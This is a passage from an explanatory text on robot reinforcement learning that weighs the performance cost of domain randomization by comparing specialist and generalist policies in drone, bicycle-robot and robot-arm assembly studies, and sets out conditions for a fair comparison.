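The performance lost to imperfect training under randomization might depend on the learning algorithm. Hamed and colleagues compared three algorithms: PPO, which learns from fresh experience and then discards it; SAC, which reuses stored experience; and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the world and plans with it. Randomization helped each algorithm on some tasks and hurt it on others, and none had a consistent advantage.

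Training time differed more. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer simulated steps than PPO, but PPO often produced a good policy sooner because it ran 2,048 simulations at once. The other two used their standard setup with a single simulation, so the comparison reflects common practice more than the algorithms themselves. Still, which method looks better can depend on whether they are compared after the same number of simulated steps or the same amount of time.

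Either choice can make a generalist policy look worse than it would after longer training. If OpenAI had trained its robot hand for the same number of steps with and without randomization, the randomized policy's slower learning would have looked like a permanent loss of performance.

### Specialists and generalists compared

The drone experiment in *GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) shows a performance loss that is easy to misread. A simulated quadrotor had to balance an upright pendulum. One policy trained with fixed physics, and another trained with masses, inertias and motor response times that varied by up to 10 percent either way.

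| Policy | Average score during training | Average score under varied physics afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed physics | 428 | 440 |
| Randomized physics | 398 | 643 |

The randomized policy scored 30 points lower than the specialist in training, but those scores aren't directly comparable because the policies earned them in different worlds. The randomized policy's score rose by 245 points between training and the later test, so training scores are a poor guide to what the finished policy can do. Under varied physics, randomization raised the score by 46 percent, which is strong evidence that it made the policy more robust. Haridevan and colleagues did not test the finished policies under fixed physics, where the specialist should have its advantage, so we can't tell whether randomization lowered performance there.

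Jenelten and colleagues, the bicycle robot's team, did make that comparison. They tested the policies in a simulator without randomization or noise. The policy trained without either was slightly slower than one trained with randomization for the same number of updates, but it survived more often, especially on the hardest trails, where its survival rate was 88 percent compared with 78 percent. The team calls the survival rates comparable, but with 4,000 simulated robots at each difficulty level, a gap of ten percentage points is too large to be luck in the tests. It could still be luck in training, since they trained each policy only once.

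Randomization therefore increased speed slightly but reduced reliability somewhat in the specialist's training environment. The extra speed may have come from easier learning. One randomization started the robot at a random forward speed, which Jenelten and colleagues found helped it discover stable riding almost immediately. On the real robot, randomization helped greatly, because policies trained without it fell at once.

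The same team also estimated how much speed a policy gains by specializing in one trail. A policy trained on a digital copy of the upper part of a mountain-bike trail averaged 5.57 meters per second in simulation. Their general policy, trained on 46 kilometers of artificial trails, averaged 3.26 on the real trail. They describe this as a 1.7-fold gain from specialization, but this compares a simulated speed with a real one. Changing the reward raised the specialist's simulated speed by a similar factor, to 9.81, and lowered its success rate from 100 to 89 percent. Jenelten and colleagues also expect the specialist to fail on the real trail, because it seems to remember landmarks from the simplified digital copy.

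### One policy for twenty assemblies

The most informative comparison on real hardware comes from a task with almost no hidden differences between worlds. In *AutoMate*, Tang, Akinola and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm to insert a part into a matching socket. They trained a separate specialist policy for each of 20 pairs of parts, then one generalist for all 20. The generalist received a numerical description of the parts' shapes, which identified the pair it was handling.

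| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 90.7% | 86.5% |
| Generalist | 80.4% | 84.5% |

The generalist's success rate was about 10 percentage points lower than the specialists' in simulation and 2 points lower on the real arm. Each real-world figure comes from 200 trials, so the 2-point difference could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a true loss of up to about 9 points. When the arm also had to find and pick up the part using a camera, the specialists succeeded in 45 of 50 trials and the generalist in 43.

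Because the generalist knew the shapes, most of its loss in simulation must come from imperfect training. Results from different training methods support this. A generalist trained from scratch by reinforcement learning succeeded in 48 percent of simulated trials. Copying the specialists' actions gave 29 percent, and letting the generalist practice while the specialists corrected it gave 31 percent. Further reinforcement learning raised this to 53 percent. The final version reached 80 percent by starting this last stage with many easy attempts, with the part already close to the socket, and gradually removing them.

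With the same parts and the same information, the generalists scored 10 to 62 points below the specialists, depending on the training method. Researchers who had tried only training from scratch might have concluded that one policy can't handle 20 assemblies. However, the successful generalist benefited from more total training, because Tang and colleagues first had to train the 20 specialists it learned from.

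### When the loss is large, small or negative

A robust policy usually loses little performance when it can observe or quickly infer what differs between worlds. AutoMate's generalist received the shapes directly, and LocoFormer, which inferred the robot's body from its history, nearly matched the specialists. The loss can also be small when the worlds differ only in appearance.

Performance losses are likely to be larger when a hidden difference between worlds requires different actions and the policy has little time to identify it. The loss is even larger when mistakes can't be undone, as the theory of memory policies predicts. The clearest example on a real robot is still the four-legged Laikago, whose top speed was 18 percent lower with randomization. Its policies were trained on masses and delays that varied more than the actual robot's, so some of that loss was probably avoidable.

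A negative loss has two possible explanations. If the specialist is working in a world other than the one it trained for, as with the bicycle robot on real ground, the generalist may be better prepared. In the specialist's own world, a perfect specialist can't do worse than the generalist, so a negative loss means that the specialist's training did not find the best policy. In that case, randomization may have helped the generalist learn, for example by starting the robot in more varied situations.

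Whether a given loss is worth accepting depends on how often the specialist would fail. Suppose a specialist scores 100 if the simulator is accurate enough and 0 otherwise, while a generalist scores 90 in both cases. The generalist has the higher average when the chance of a serious simulator error exceeds 10 percent. That chance may be lower for a robot with well-measured parts on a known factory floor, but it is probably much higher for a legged robot outdoors.

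### A fair test

Few comparisons separate the cost of robustness from other differences between policies. A fair test would need to meet several conditions:

- The specialist works in its own world, because otherwise its errors about the world hide the generalist's loss.
- Both policies have the same training budget, and a second test lets both train until they stop improving. The first test measures what robustness costs in practice, and the second measures what remains when training is no longer the limit.
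- Both networks have the same size, with larger networks tried as well, since a network that is big enough for one world may be too small for many.
- Both policies have memory, because a specialist can also use its history to reduce sensor noise or estimate speed.
- The researchers train each policy several times and spend equal effort on tuning its rewards and ranges.

Researchers could identify the sources of the loss by adding two generalists to the comparison, one that receives the true simulator settings and one without memory. The performance gap between the specialists and the generalist that receives the settings would measure the loss from imperfect training and limited network size. The gap between that generalist and the one with memory would mostly measure the performance still lost because the policy doesn't know the settings. The gap between the generalists with and without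 memory would measure how much memory improves performance.

Kumar and colleagues trained three of these four kinds of policy for their walking robot. In simulation, the uninformed policies succeeded less often than the informed one, by about 14 percentage points without memory and 3 with it. The researchers trained no specialists, so their results don't show how much performance the informed policy lost by learning every world at once.
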